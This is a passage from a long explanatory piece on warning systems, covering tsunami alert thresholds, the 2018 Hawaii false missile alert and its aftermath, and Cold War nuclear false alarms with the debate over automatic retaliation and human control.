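Waiting 14 minutes would have been indefensible for Humboldt County, on the coast nearest the earthquake, because nobody there had that much time to spare. San Francisco would have lost less than a fifth of its time and still had more than an hour. The centre could have issued a watch for the Bay Area, which would have told officials to prepare without setting off phone alerts. The NOAA Science Advisory Board believes that a judgement like the one made for Puerto Rico would have greatly reduced the confusion in California. That is persuasive for the Bay Area but not for Humboldt County.

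But Jackie Caplan-Auerbach, a seismologist at Western Washington University, told Owen that a place as crowded as the Bay Area needs time to evacuate. Still, people who have to leave usually don't have far to go. In Berkeley, the mapped hazard zone ends at 4th Street, close to the shore.

The weather service sends tsunami warnings to the zones it uses for weather forecasts, so phones in the Berkeley hills sounded alerts even though no tsunami could reach them. The 2026 analysis by the state and territory tsunami programmes recommends using alert areas drawn by the states and adding more points along the coast where a warning can begin or end. Officials can draw these areas in advance, so using them need not delay an alert.

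### Kamchatka, July 2025: the same alert, different coasts

The Kamchatka earthquake tested warning centres over much greater distances. Japan's agency first estimated its magnitude at about 8.0 and issued an advisory for waves of up to 1 m. About 75 minutes after the earthquake, it raised its magnitude estimate to 8.7 and its wave forecast to 3 m. The first estimate was much too low, as in 2011, but the source was so far away that the correction still came before the first waves reached Japan.

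Japanese authorities advised about 2 million people to evacuate, and the highest wave measured there was about 1.3 m. Hawaii evacuated its coast, and the water at Kahului, on Maui, rose about 1.7 m. Chile evacuated about 1.4 million people, and the waves on its northern coast were only about 60 cm, according to early reports. Near the source, waves of several metres flooded the port of Severo-Kurilsk in Russia.

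Whether these alerts were too broad depends on the coast. By the US standard of 1 m, a warning was correct for Kahului and for the Japanese port with the highest wave, but many other places under the Japanese warning had much smaller waves. In northern Chile, a US-style advisory to stay off beaches and out of harbours would have matched the early readings, and officials had many hours to narrow the evacuation as measurements came in from across the Pacific. Some extra caution is justified because a wave forecast at 60 cm could exceed a metre if the forecast is wrong by a factor of two, and the first wave may not be the largest, but these are not reasons to treat a whole coast alike.

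Alert levels between "leave" and "do nothing" help only if people understand them. After the Kamchatka alerts, emergency managers in San Mateo County, south of San Francisco, acknowledged that residents should not have to guess what "Tsunami Advisory" means (San Mateo County Emergency Management, 2025). The National Weather Service announced in 2021 that it would drop "advisory" from its messages because many people misunderstood the term in weather alerts.

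State tsunami programmes objected that, without that level, any coast where waves of more than a foot (0.3 m) were expected would get phone alerts and sirens, because a "warning" would be the only alert left for it. A change meant to simplify the wording would in effect cut the threshold for a mass alert from 1 m to 0.3 m. The programmes expect this to cause needless evacuations, in which people could be hurt, and think the public might take later warnings less seriously.

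### Choosing the level of caution in advance

Every rule described so far turns an uncertain forecast into a single answer that doesn't show how much caution went into it. For example, adding a safety margin to the magnitude is partly a political choice about how many false alerts to accept, even if a scientist makes it. In *Probabilistic tsunami forecasting for early warning*, Selva, Lorito and colleagues (2021) propose that scientists calculate how likely each wave height is, and that public authorities decide beforehand how likely a dangerous wave must be to justify an alert.

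The calculation starts when the first location and magnitude are ready, typically 3 to 8 minutes after an earthquake in the Mediterranean. A computer then:

1. collects the earthquakes that could fit these readings, with different magnitudes, depths and fault directions;
2. gives each possible earthquake a weight, according to how well it fits the data and what geologists know about faults in the area;
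3. looks up a tsunami simulation for each one, which scientists have run in advance;
4. adds up the weighted results to get the probability of each wave height at each point on the coast.

In symbols, the chance that the wave height *X* at a given place will exceed some level *x* is

*P*(*X* > *x*) = Σ *P*(*X* > *x* | *sᵢ*) × *P*(*sᵢ*),

where *sᵢ* is one of the possible earthquakes and *P*(*sᵢ*) is its weight. For an earthquake off Algeria in 2003, the sum covered about 15,000 possibilities. The computation takes less than two minutes, so an alert could still meet the Mediterranean centres' target of 10 to 15 minutes.

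Authorities set the level of caution by choosing which percentile of the forecast determines the alert. Selva and colleagues use three Mediterranean alert levels: information below 10 cm, advisory from 10 to 50 cm, and watch, the highest, above 50 cm. Suppose the forecast for a harbour has a median of 8 cm, an 85th percentile of 30 cm and a 99th percentile of 70 cm. A median rule would produce an information message, an 85th-percentile rule an advisory, and a 99th-percentile rule a watch.

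Each percentile corresponds to an alert threshold in the basic cost-benefit rule. Using the 99th percentile means issuing a watch when there is at least a 1% chance of waves above 50 cm. Under that rule, this makes sense if the benefit of a timely alert is 99 times the harm of a false one. Using the median is right only if the benefit and harm are equal.

Selva and colleagues compared several methods on 13 earthquakes, using every forecast point with observations. Here, a miss is an alert level that was too low, and a false alarm is one that was too high.

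| How the method sets the alert level | Missed alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the probability forecast | 14% | Under 1% |
| 99th percentile of the probability forecast | Under 1% | 53% |
| Single best-matching simulation | 11% | About 3% |
| Existing cautious rules | About 3% | About 55% |

Moving from the median to the 99th percentile nearly eliminated the misses, but more than half the alert levels were then too high. The 80th and 85th percentiles gave results in between. The most cautious setting did slightly better than the existing cautious rules on both kinds of error, though with so few earthquakes, seven of which produced no observed tsunami, the difference may not mean much. More usefully, authorities could see roughly how many errors of each kind to expect from each setting.

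The Algerian earthquake shows why a warning system might use a high percentile of the forecast. Its tsunami damaged boats and harbours in the Balearic Islands, where the shape of the harbours amplified the waves beyond the central forecast. Only the cautious, high-percentile settings would have covered the highest readings.

The method also removes the sudden jumps that come with fixed magnitude thresholds. In the first minutes after an earthquake near the Greek island of Samos in October 2020, estimates hovered around magnitude 7.0, a threshold in the Italian centre's rules. Those rules would have alerted 297 points on the coast for a magnitude just below 7.0 and 1,107 for one just above it. A small change in magnitude changes a probability forecast only slightly. The method would also have accounted for the sideways movement of the fault off California in 2024, and so might have given the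 Bay Area a lower alert level without relying on one scientist's judgement under pressure.

As of 2021, no international tsunami centre used a formal method of this kind. The method's main weakness is that its range of possible earthquakes has to include the real one. If a centre in March 2011 had entered a magnitude of 7.9 and given almost no weight to anything above 8.5, even the 99th percentile of its forecast would probably have been far too low. Japan's rule of assuming the largest plausible earthquake is cruder, but it does not depend on the first estimate being nearly right.

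## The false missile alert in Hawaii, 2018

At 8:07 a.m. on Saturday 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii received a warning of an incoming ballistic missile that ended with the words "This is not a drill." An officer at the state's emergency agency had sent it during a drill. No instrument had detected anything, whereas duty scientists at a tsunami centre judge a signal that instruments have already picked up. The agency corrected the error on social media after 13 minutes, but took 38 minutes to correct it on the phones, radios and televisions that had carried the alert.

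A person issued this alert, and an automated relay then passed it to the public within seconds, before anyone along the way could question it.

### A drill at shift change

In April 2017, Hawaii began preparing for a North Korean missile attack. In an attack, US Pacific Command, the military headquarters for the region, would telephone the watch centre of the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency. Officers there would sound sirens and send an alert through Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA) and the Emergency Alert System (EAS), which uses radio and television. Both systems take messages from a gateway run by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

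In a drill, the officers simulated most of these steps but did send a test message, which was supposed to stop at the gateway. The state's own inquiry, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), counted 26 earlier drills without a mishap.

*False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) describes the events of that morning for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasters and phone companies. The midnight shift had already completed one missile drill that night. Its supervisor decided to run another, without warning the officers, during the handover to the day shift, because that would be a difficult time to respond. The day supervisor knew about the plan but thought the drill was for the outgoing shift, and so was not there to supervise it.

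| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:05 | The midnight supervisor phones the day shift, posing as Pacific Command, and plays a recording |
| 8:07 | An officer sends the live alert |
| 8:08 | The officer's own phone sounds, and staff realise the public has received the alert |
| 8:10 | The agency tells Pacific Command and the Honolulu police that there is no missile |
| 8:12 | Staff stop further transmission of the alert, but this sends nothing new to the public |
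| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on Facebook and Twitter |
| 8:27 | Staff discuss sending a correction over WEA and EAS |
| 8:31 | An official logs in to write it |
| 8:45 | The correction goes out |

The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but in between used the script for a real attack, including the sentence "this is not a drill". Most of the officers who heard it over the speakerphone understood that it was an exercise. But the officer at the alert terminal chose the live missile alert from a menu that listed live and test messages together. The confirmation prompt had the same wording as the one for a test, and the officer clicked "yes".

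### From a wrong click to a mistaken belief

On the day of the alert, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) blamed human error and ruled out hacking. State officials then said that someone doing a routine test had hit the live alert button (MPR News, *Missile alert mistake feeds doubts about real emergency*, 2018). If so, the cause was a slip that a better menu might have prevented.

The explanation changed on 30 January, when Wiley presented the FCC's preliminary findings. In a written statement, the officer claimed to have heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise", and to have believed that the attack was real. Wiley was cautious about this claim because the officer had refused an interview, but noted that the officer had correctly remembered a phrase that should not have been in the recording. By April the FCC had accepted the account, and it concluded in its final report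 that the officer "intended to initiate a real-world emergency alert" (quoted in Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, 2019, *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*).

This finding still depends heavily on the officer's own word, though Oliveira's interviews give it some support. Colleagues recalled that the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before. When told to cancel the alert, the officer sat still and seemed confused, and a colleague had to take over the mouse.

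Colour-coded menus and clearer prompts can prevent a wrong click, but they help much less when an officer mistakenly believes a missile is coming, because that officer will confirm even the clearest prompt.

### Nobody could stop the relay

After the click, the message went through FEMA's gateway to the phone companies and broadcasters. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, testified for the FCC that the four national carriers serving Hawaii received and transmitted it within seconds, as did most broadcasters and cable systems. Neither WEA nor EAS lets carriers or broadcasters question whether an alert is wrong.

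Some broadcasters did not relay the message, but only because they had not set their equipment to forward this type of alert automatically. The FCC treated this as a fault to fix, so the false alert led to a more automatic relay.

Stations were probably right to relay the alert without checking it first. A radio station cannot detect a missile, and its staff could only have phoned the emergency agency, whose lines were so busy that some callers could not get through. Hara (2018), in *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report*, adds that the agency's website received over 40,000 hits within three minutes and that its servers crashed five minutes later. A check by broadcasters would have delayed every real alert while catching few false ones. The check makes more sense at the start of the chain, where staff can find out whether the danger is real.

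### Where the 38 minutes went

The agency's staff knew about the mistake almost at once. According to Oliveira, whose times differ from the FCC's by about a minute, people who phoned the watch centre at 8:07 and 8:08 learned that the alert was false. At 8:09 the midnight supervisor told the county emergency offices that it was false.

Consulting FEMA took little time, although the delay in retracting the alert is commonly attributed to Hawaii waiting for federal permission. Once the state agency got through to FEMA, the two sides agreed on the type of message in 45 seconds. State officials mistakenly believed that they had to consult FEMA. McAvoy and Jones's *FEMA says Hawaii didn't need approval to retract missile alert* reported that Hawaii had had the authority to retract its own alerts since 2012.

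In the FCC's timeline, staff met to discuss a correction over WEA and EAS 20 minutes after the false alert. An official logged in 4 minutes later, after a call to FEMA, and the message went out 14 minutes after that. Hara mostly blames the lack of any preparation for a false alert. The missile checklist had 20 steps but none for correcting a mistake, and the software had no prewritten correction. Oliveira found that the agency's planners had already noticed the need for an "all clear" message, but no one had written one, even after three formal exercises in December 2017.

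Other gaps slowed the informal correction. The checklist did not tell staff to call the agency's public information officer. Governor David Ige learned of the error at 8:09 but did not repost the correction until 8:24. He later said the delay was because he had forgotten his Twitter password.

Two Japanese organizations have corrected false warnings faster. A few days after the Hawaii alert, the broadcaster NHK mistakenly sent a missile warning and deleted it after several minutes. In 2026, Japan's weather agency withdrew a false earthquake warning after eight minutes.

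### What would have prevented the alert

The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the long delay in correcting it, but the two failures require different safeguards. The judgements below assume that the officer believed an attack was under way.

| Safeguard | Prevents this alert? | Shortens the false alarm? |
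|---|---|---|
| A second officer must approve | Yes | Not needed |
| Staff call Pacific Command back before sending | Yes | Not needed |
| The day supervisor is in the room | Probably | Perhaps |
| The recording omits "this is not a drill" | Probably | No |
| Test and live alerts have separate log-ins | Probably not | No |
| The prompt names the live missile alert | Probably not | No |
| A correction is ready to send | No | Yes, by about half an hour |
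| The agency must correct errors over WEA and EAS | No | Only if it can do so quickly |

A second person's approval is the most convincing of these. McGinnis told senators that it would have prevented the alert, because the officer was the only one who thought the attack was real. Hara found that some shifts did not require two people for a missile alert, and the software let one officer act alone.

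A second officer could not be relied on to stop every false alert. If the recording had left out the word "exercise", both officers might have believed it. After frequent drills, the second officer could also start approving messages without reading them. Calling Pacific Command on a known number would be a stronger check, since its staff knew there had been no launch.

Separate test and live systems would have prevented a wrong click. Wiley found that other agencies commonly keep the two apart with different log-in screens or applications and visible markings. But an officer who believed the attack was real would have logged in to the live system. A drill might still be safer on a computer that cannot send public alerts, as Hara recommended, because the officer would have to get up and change machines to send one.

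A correction prepared in advance would have done the most to limit the harm. Staff could have sent it at 8:12 a.m., when they stopped further transmission of the alert, and the public would have had it 33 minutes sooner. Having one ready would do no harm in a real attack. Sending it over Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA) and the Emergency Alert System (EAS) matters because many people who receive an alert on a phone do not follow the agency on social media.

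### Thirty seconds out of twelve minutes

A second approval need not take much of the time available in a real attack. The Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018) put a missile's flight time from North Korea at about 20 minutes. Pacific Command would need about 5 minutes to notify the state, leaving roughly 12 to 15 minutes to warn people and for them to take shelter. A second officer in the same room who took 30 seconds to approve the alert would use about 4% of a 12-minute window.

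The earlier formula shows when a second officer's check is worthwhile. Suppose the second officer stops 90% of false alerts and wrongly stops 1% of true ones, and the delay destroys 4% of the benefit. If one in a hundred of the alerts an officer wants to send is for a real attack, the check is worthwhile unless the benefit of a timely alert is more than about 1,800 times the harm of a false one. If half of them are for real attacks, the threshold drops to about 18 times.

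A timely warning of a nuclear strike on a city could easily do more good than 18 false alerts would do harm. The case for requiring a second approval therefore depends on real attacks being much rarer than mistaken alerts. In Hawaii, 27 drills had produced one mistaken alert, and there had been no attacks. During a war, attacks could become likely enough to weaken the case for a second approval.

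The other danger is that the second officer is away from the desk. Oliveira reported that the watch centre had four vacant posts and that shifts could have as few as two people. If one of them is away, a rule that always requires two approvals could block a real alert. One solution would be to let the first officer send the alert alone if nobody responds within a minute, which would turn the approval into a veto. This would not have weakened the check on 13 January, when several people were in the room.

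The corrections also came late. Anyone who believed the alert would have expected the missile to hit by about 8:22. The social media correction came just before then, and the phone correction came more than 20 minutes after the expected impact.

### What residents did and felt

Researchers disagree about how many people took shelter. *The Hawaii nuclear alert* (Gissing and Avci, 2018) analysed media interviews with 207 people who had received the warning and found that 136, about two-thirds, took protective action. But most people surveyed for *Death was not in the agenda for the day* (DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues, 2019) first looked for more information instead of seeking shelter at once, according to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*.

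Part of the difference comes from definitions. Gissing and Avci count phoning or texting other people as a protective action. At most 70 of their 207 interviewees, about a third, described seeking shelter in their building, leaving for another building or getting out of the open. Neither sample represents Hawaii as a whole, because journalists chose the people in one and the people in the other were volunteers who responded to social media and email messages.

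To check whether the alert was real, 26 of the people interviewed looked at social media, 16 searched websites and 16 listened for sirens. The state's sirens stayed silent, a useful clue that the alert was false, and four people did nothing because they heard none. But some military bases sounded their own sirens, which seemed to confirm the threat to people nearby. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (2025), the record of a 2018 hearing in Honolulu, includes Representative Colleen Hanabusa's account of workers fleeing Pearl Harbor after sirens went off there. She also recalled a television banner claiming that Pacific Command had confirmed the threat.

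Fifty-one of Gissing and Avci's interviewees said they were fearful, 21 panicked and 13 calm. Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver studied 1.2 million tweets by 14,830 people who probably lived in Hawaii, from six weeks before the alert to 18 days after it. UC Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii's false missile alert* reports that the anxiety expressed in the tweets rose by 3.4% every 15 minutes until the formal correction. That is a rise of roughly 9% over 38 minutes, which seems small for people who thought they might die. But tweets are a rough measure of fear, and people who were hiding or calling their families may not have posted.

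Some users stayed anxious for at least two days. According to ISHN's *How we react to stress*, those who had been least anxious before the alert took the longest to settle, about 41 hours, compared with 23 hours for the middle group.

The alert may also have encouraged some people to prepare. In *Level of Emergency Preparedness Before and After a False Missile Alert* (2019), Qureshi, Glauberman and colleagues surveyed 209 adults on Oahu over six to eight weeks after the event. People who reported more anxiety were more likely to make and practise an emergency plan afterwards. The study used a convenience sample, so the result may not apply to other residents.

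### Did people trust the next alert?

Fowlkes (2018), in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*, told Congress that the false alert had damaged the credibility of alert messages. Murthy and colleagues compared 5,880 tweets from the 38 minutes before the formal correction with 8,650 from the 38 minutes after it. Distrust of the authorities emerged as a theme only in the later group, along with anger about the delay and complaints about not knowing how to shelter. They did not report how many tweets expressed each theme, so distrust could have been widespread or limited to a minority.

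Respondents in DeYoung and colleagues' study expected to trust future tsunami warnings more than future missile warnings. This suggests that the false alert damaged trust in missile warnings more than trust in tsunami warnings, although the difference could also reflect people in Hawaii having more experience with tsunami warnings. Some respondents did not trust their local government to handle any future emergency. None of these studies measured how people responded to a later alert, which would be much better evidence than how they expected to respond.

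### New rules, 2018 to 2026

Within days of the false alert, Hawaii suspended its missile drills, required two people for every test and live missile alert, and set up a cancellation that staff could trigger within seconds. The FCC's advice to other states in April 2018 was narrower. It recommended a second approval for tests and for high-impact alerts that affect a large share of the population, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. A local official could still send a smaller flood or fire warning alone.

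Later that year, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security recommended that FEMA require software vendors to train the agencies that use their products, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *New missile alert report urges FEMA to make changes* (2018).

The biggest change was to give the federal government primary authority to issue missile alerts. At the Honolulu hearing, Senator Brian Schatz argued that the federal government should warn the public because it would be the first to know about a missile. Congress agreed and passed a law in December 2019. The change took effect in April 2020, according to the U.S. Code's *Integrated public alert and warning system* (2020). The homeland security secretary could delegate this authority to a state only after telling Congress, within 180 days of the law's passage, that a federal alert was not feasible or not in the interest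 of national security.

This removes the telephone call between Pacific Command and a state officer, where the misunderstanding arose in 2018, but a federal mistake could now reach several states at once.

The same law required FEMA to write minimum requirements for all agencies that use its gateway. These requirements had to cover whether one person may start an alert, how to test the system without sending an alert by accident, and what to tell the public after a false alert. The law does not require a second approval. FEMA must also report to Congress within 15 days of any false alert by a state, tribal or local official.

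In 2021 the FCC adopted rules that let governments report false alerts to it and required states to review their EAS plans every year. Its 2026 proposals would change how alerts are delivered by letting broadcasters run EAS on software instead of dedicated hardware and by retiring the old 90-character phone messages.

### When rockets leave only seconds

Automatic warnings make more sense for rocket attacks on Israel. Radar detects a launch, software predicts where the rocket will land, and sirens sound in the threatened area. People in towns beside Gaza may have about 15 seconds to reach shelter, and people in Tel Aviv about 90. Waiting 30 seconds for approval would use up all of the time near Gaza and a third of the time in Tel Aviv. In March 2018 the system mistook machine-gun fire from Gaza for rockets, set off sirens and launched interceptors. Such errors do less harm than Hawaii's false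 alert because the warnings usually cover a much smaller area and people are used to spending a few minutes in a shelter. Rocket attacks on Israel have also been far more common than missile attacks on Hawaii, so a larger share of the warnings are correct.

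## Nuclear attack warning: minutes to decide and no way back

A mistaken rocket siren near Gaza sends people to shelters for a few minutes, but nobody can call back a nuclear missile launched in response to a mistaken warning. Leaders may have only minutes to order nuclear retaliation, so it would be an obvious candidate for automatic action if a lack of time were enough to justify it. The United States and the Soviet Union automated much of their warning systems but left the launch order to people.

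### Two or three minutes for the president

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States from Russia. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater, describes the American warning system. Satellites detect the heat of the rocket motors shortly after launch, and radars pick up the missiles themselves some minutes later. Because the two kinds of sensor detect different things, a false signal in one is unlikely to appear in the other.

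Launch under attack is the option to fire US ICBMs before incoming missiles destroy them. *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, shows that assessing the warning and launching the missiles take up most of the half hour available. NTI estimates that this leaves the president 2 to 3 minutes at best to weigh the options. Missiles fired from a submarine near the coast leave even less time. A 1960s radar system gave 3 to 7 minutes' warning of them, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

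This deadline comes partly from a choice of strategy. It applies to missiles in silos, which an attack could destroy, but submarines hidden at sea can retaliate hours later. In 1979 William Odom, an officer on the White House national security staff, objected to adding launch under attack to the war plan. In a memo published by the National Security Archive (2019), he argued that the warning systems were "just not good enough" and that the US missiles would hit empty Soviet silos.

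The American procedure also separated the warning from the response. When sensors or computers indicated a possible attack, officers at four command posts compared their data in a conference call. If the threat looked possible, they held a second-level conference with more senior commanders. A third level would have included the president. Hart and Goldwater counted 78 first-level conferences in 1979 about possible threats to North America, in addition to 1,544 routine ones. Only four incidents reached the second level between January 1979 and June 1980, and none reached the third.

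Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and ICBMs, could act much sooner by having its duty officer send bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. This protected the bombers, and the officer could reverse it by telling the crews to shut the engines down.

### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live screens of NORAD, the US-Canadian command in Colorado that assesses missile warnings. The system automatically passed it to other command centres. The best account is Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Jimmy Carter, which Odom forwarded within the White House (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979).

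The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon compared it with data directly from the satellites and radars, which were working normally and had detected nothing. Both centres noticed the discrepancy in less than a minute, and NORAD began to notice it at about the same time. By Brown's account, a second-level conference judged the warning false in under six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight.

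By then, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard. Kimball (2019) writes that US bombers and missiles also went on full alert, but Brown told Carter in a report that no US nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown had a reason to be reassuring, but his report is a detailed internal account written within two weeks of the incident.

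NORAD then built a separate facility for testing software, which GAO expected to prevent a repeat (*NORAD's Missile Warning System*, 1981). Before the facility was ready, a smaller error occurred in March 1980, when a radar site that was not yet in service mistook a simulated target for a real one, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980).

Sources disagree about the date of one well-known story about these alarms. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other sensors showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, and Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The 3 a.m. call fits June better, since that alarm began at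 about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, but Gates blamed a misplaced exercise tape, which fits November.

### June 1980: zeros that turned into twos

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to test the lines. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. Early on 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

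The times below come from the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), which is another report from Brown to Carter, and from Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), a NORAD talking paper.

| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 2 | SAC sends bomber crews to start their engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 ICBMs |
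| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a first-level conference |
| 24 | The duty officer raises it to the second level |
| 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed no missiles, the numbers didn't fit the pattern of a real attack, and they differed between posts. At one point the Pentagon's screen showed 220 ICBMs that had supposedly already hit.

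Yet the incident lasted about as long as an ICBM's flight. Hart and Goldwater report that the duty officer called the second-level conference to close the matter and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference checklist included preparing the Pacific command post aircraft for takeoff, and it left after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. The officers had judged the evidence correctly but kept following a procedure written for a real threat.

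NORAD's own screen never showed the false numbers, because its data came by another route. This helped its staff reject the alarm, but they could not see what their computer was sending to everyone else. Three days later, the fault came back while they were trying to reproduce it. A software fix meant to catch it failed, and SAC's crews started their engines again. This time NORAD expressed no confidence in the data almost at once, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes.

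The remedies kept people in charge and gave them better evidence. NORAD changed the format of its test messages and added a screen showing what it sent out. Budura records a new rule that SAC would prepare its forces only after NORAD expressed at least medium confidence or SAC received data directly from the sensors.

Brown told Carter that human safeguards had worked well, but he worried that repeated false alarms would lead someone to ignore a real warning. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that officers might have launched bombers or done worse if the false data had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

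### September 1983: five missiles from one patch of sunlight

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system that had entered service less than a year earlier reported a missile launch from the United States. It soon reported four more, and the warning changed to "missile attack". Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command at the satellite centre south of Moscow.

The crew tested the equipment and software and found no fault, but the picture from the satellite's sensors did not confirm the launches (Podvig 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*). Petrov also reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with so few missiles, and he knew that the new system was unreliable. In the earlier formula, Petrov started with a very low *p*, and the machine's confidence did not raise it much.

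Petrov reached this judgement in less than five minutes, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000), and reported a false alarm. In an interview quoted by the Sun Journal, he said he had been "not even close to 100 percent" sure and had waited about 15 minutes to see whether missiles would land.

The probable cause was sunlight. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, calculate that the sun, the satellite and the US missile fields had lined up so that high clouds could reflect light into the sensors. The five reported launches therefore looked like five separate pieces of evidence but had a single cause, as did the Nevada seismometer failures that occurred together. The Soviet Union later added a satellite that watched the missile fields from an angle the same reflection could not reach.

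The false alarm probably came less close to causing a nuclear war than people imply when they credit Petrov with preventing one. The alarm had already gone up the chain of command automatically, and at least three higher command centres stood between Petrov and a decision. "Nobody would've pressed the button," Podvig told Korducki (2025) in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*. Podvig thinks that, on a warning alone, Soviet leaders would at most have issued a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. They would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The evidence for this is thin because few documents are available and most of what is known comes from memoirs and interviews.

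Two other Soviet errors support Podvig's view. In January 1978 a radar commander ran training data on a live computer to impress a visiting party official. The resulting alarm about a Chinese attack reached every higher command centre. Officers did not start the launch procedure, and they called off the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about 30 missile command centres. All but one recognised the mistake, and the other put its unit on alert.

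### The case for automatic retaliation

The argument for taking people out of the launch decision is more about deterrence than speed. Each of its four premises has a counterargument.

1. **A country deters a nuclear attack by making retaliation certain.** Certainty may not be necessary. An attacker who thinks retaliation merely likely still risks losing its cities. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.
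2. **A surprise strike could kill the leaders or cut their communications before they order retaliation.** This is a real weakness, especially against missiles from nearby submarines. But a country can also address it with backup command posts, several communication channels and officers who have authority to act if the leaders are dead.
3. **Machines can establish that an attack has happened.** The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 all looked like attacks to some part of the system. Requiring both satellites and radars to agree would have blocked the sunlight error. It would not have helped a computer that took its data from NORAD's outgoing messages in June 1980, because the fault arose after the sensor data had been combined.
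4. **An enemy that knows retaliation is automatic will not attack.** This works only if the enemy knows about the system and believes in it. The same enemy would also know that a fault could destroy its cities, which might tempt it to attack the system's sensors or computers in a crisis.

Error is the most serious problem because real attacks are so rare. NORAD told Hart and Goldwater that its equipment sent out false information two or three times a year. Suppose there are two errors a year, and without automatic retaliation there would be a nuclear attack once in 1,000 years. If a second, independent check stopped 99.9% of the errors, an automatic system would still launch by mistake about once in 500 years. Even if it deterred every attack, it would cause twice as many nuclear wars as it prevented.

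These figures are hypothetical, and a machine that waited for nuclear explosions would make far fewer mistakes than one that relied on warning sensors. But the 99.9% assumes that the checks fail independently, and an explosion or a large power failure could cut off the leaders' communications and damage several sensors at once. People in charge could still decide not to launch. Podvig writes that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for a single nuclear explosion, presumably because they would have taken it for an accident.

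### Perimeter, the "Dead Hand"

The Soviet Union considered automatic retaliation. Podvig's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) quotes a 1985 document in which a senior party official, Oleg Belyakov, complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had received too little attention. Leaders would have switched the system on in a crisis and notified the adversary. According to Podvig, the idea lacked support and the Soviet command system never operated this way.

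People often confuse that proposal with Perimeter, a real communication system that used rockets to send launch orders directly to missile silos if other channels had failed. In Podvig's reconstruction, leaders who suspected an attack could issue the preliminary command, which authorised a reserve command post to order a launch. The post could do so only after it had confirmed nuclear explosions and lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post.

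Sources disagree about what happened next. RAND describes "Dead Hand" as an automated system that allows a launch without oversight from national leaders. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes a system that passes launch authority to one person in a bunker. Podvig thinks that someone in the chain of command still had to assess the situation, but that nobody outside knows how much freedom the post's operators had. Podvig's account deserves the most weight because it is the most detailed and draws on Soviet documents. It describes a form of advance approval that still requires a later human decision.

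### Promises to keep people in control

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment in 2022 to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. That wording covers the information leaders receive as well as the final order.

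US law leaves the launch decision to the president in practice. A provision in the defense act signed in December 2024 makes it US policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires deliberate human action. The provision contains no penalty or inspection procedure.

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution urging nuclear-armed states to keep human control over command systems that use AI. The United States and Russia voted against it. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, but it never regulated how either side decides to launch.

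Russia's published doctrine has put more emphasis on warning data. Since 2020 it has listed reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies as a possible ground for using nuclear weapons, and in 2024 Russia extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks the wording may be meant to keep adversaries uncertain and that the underlying procedure has probably changed little.

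### A human decision based on a machine's picture

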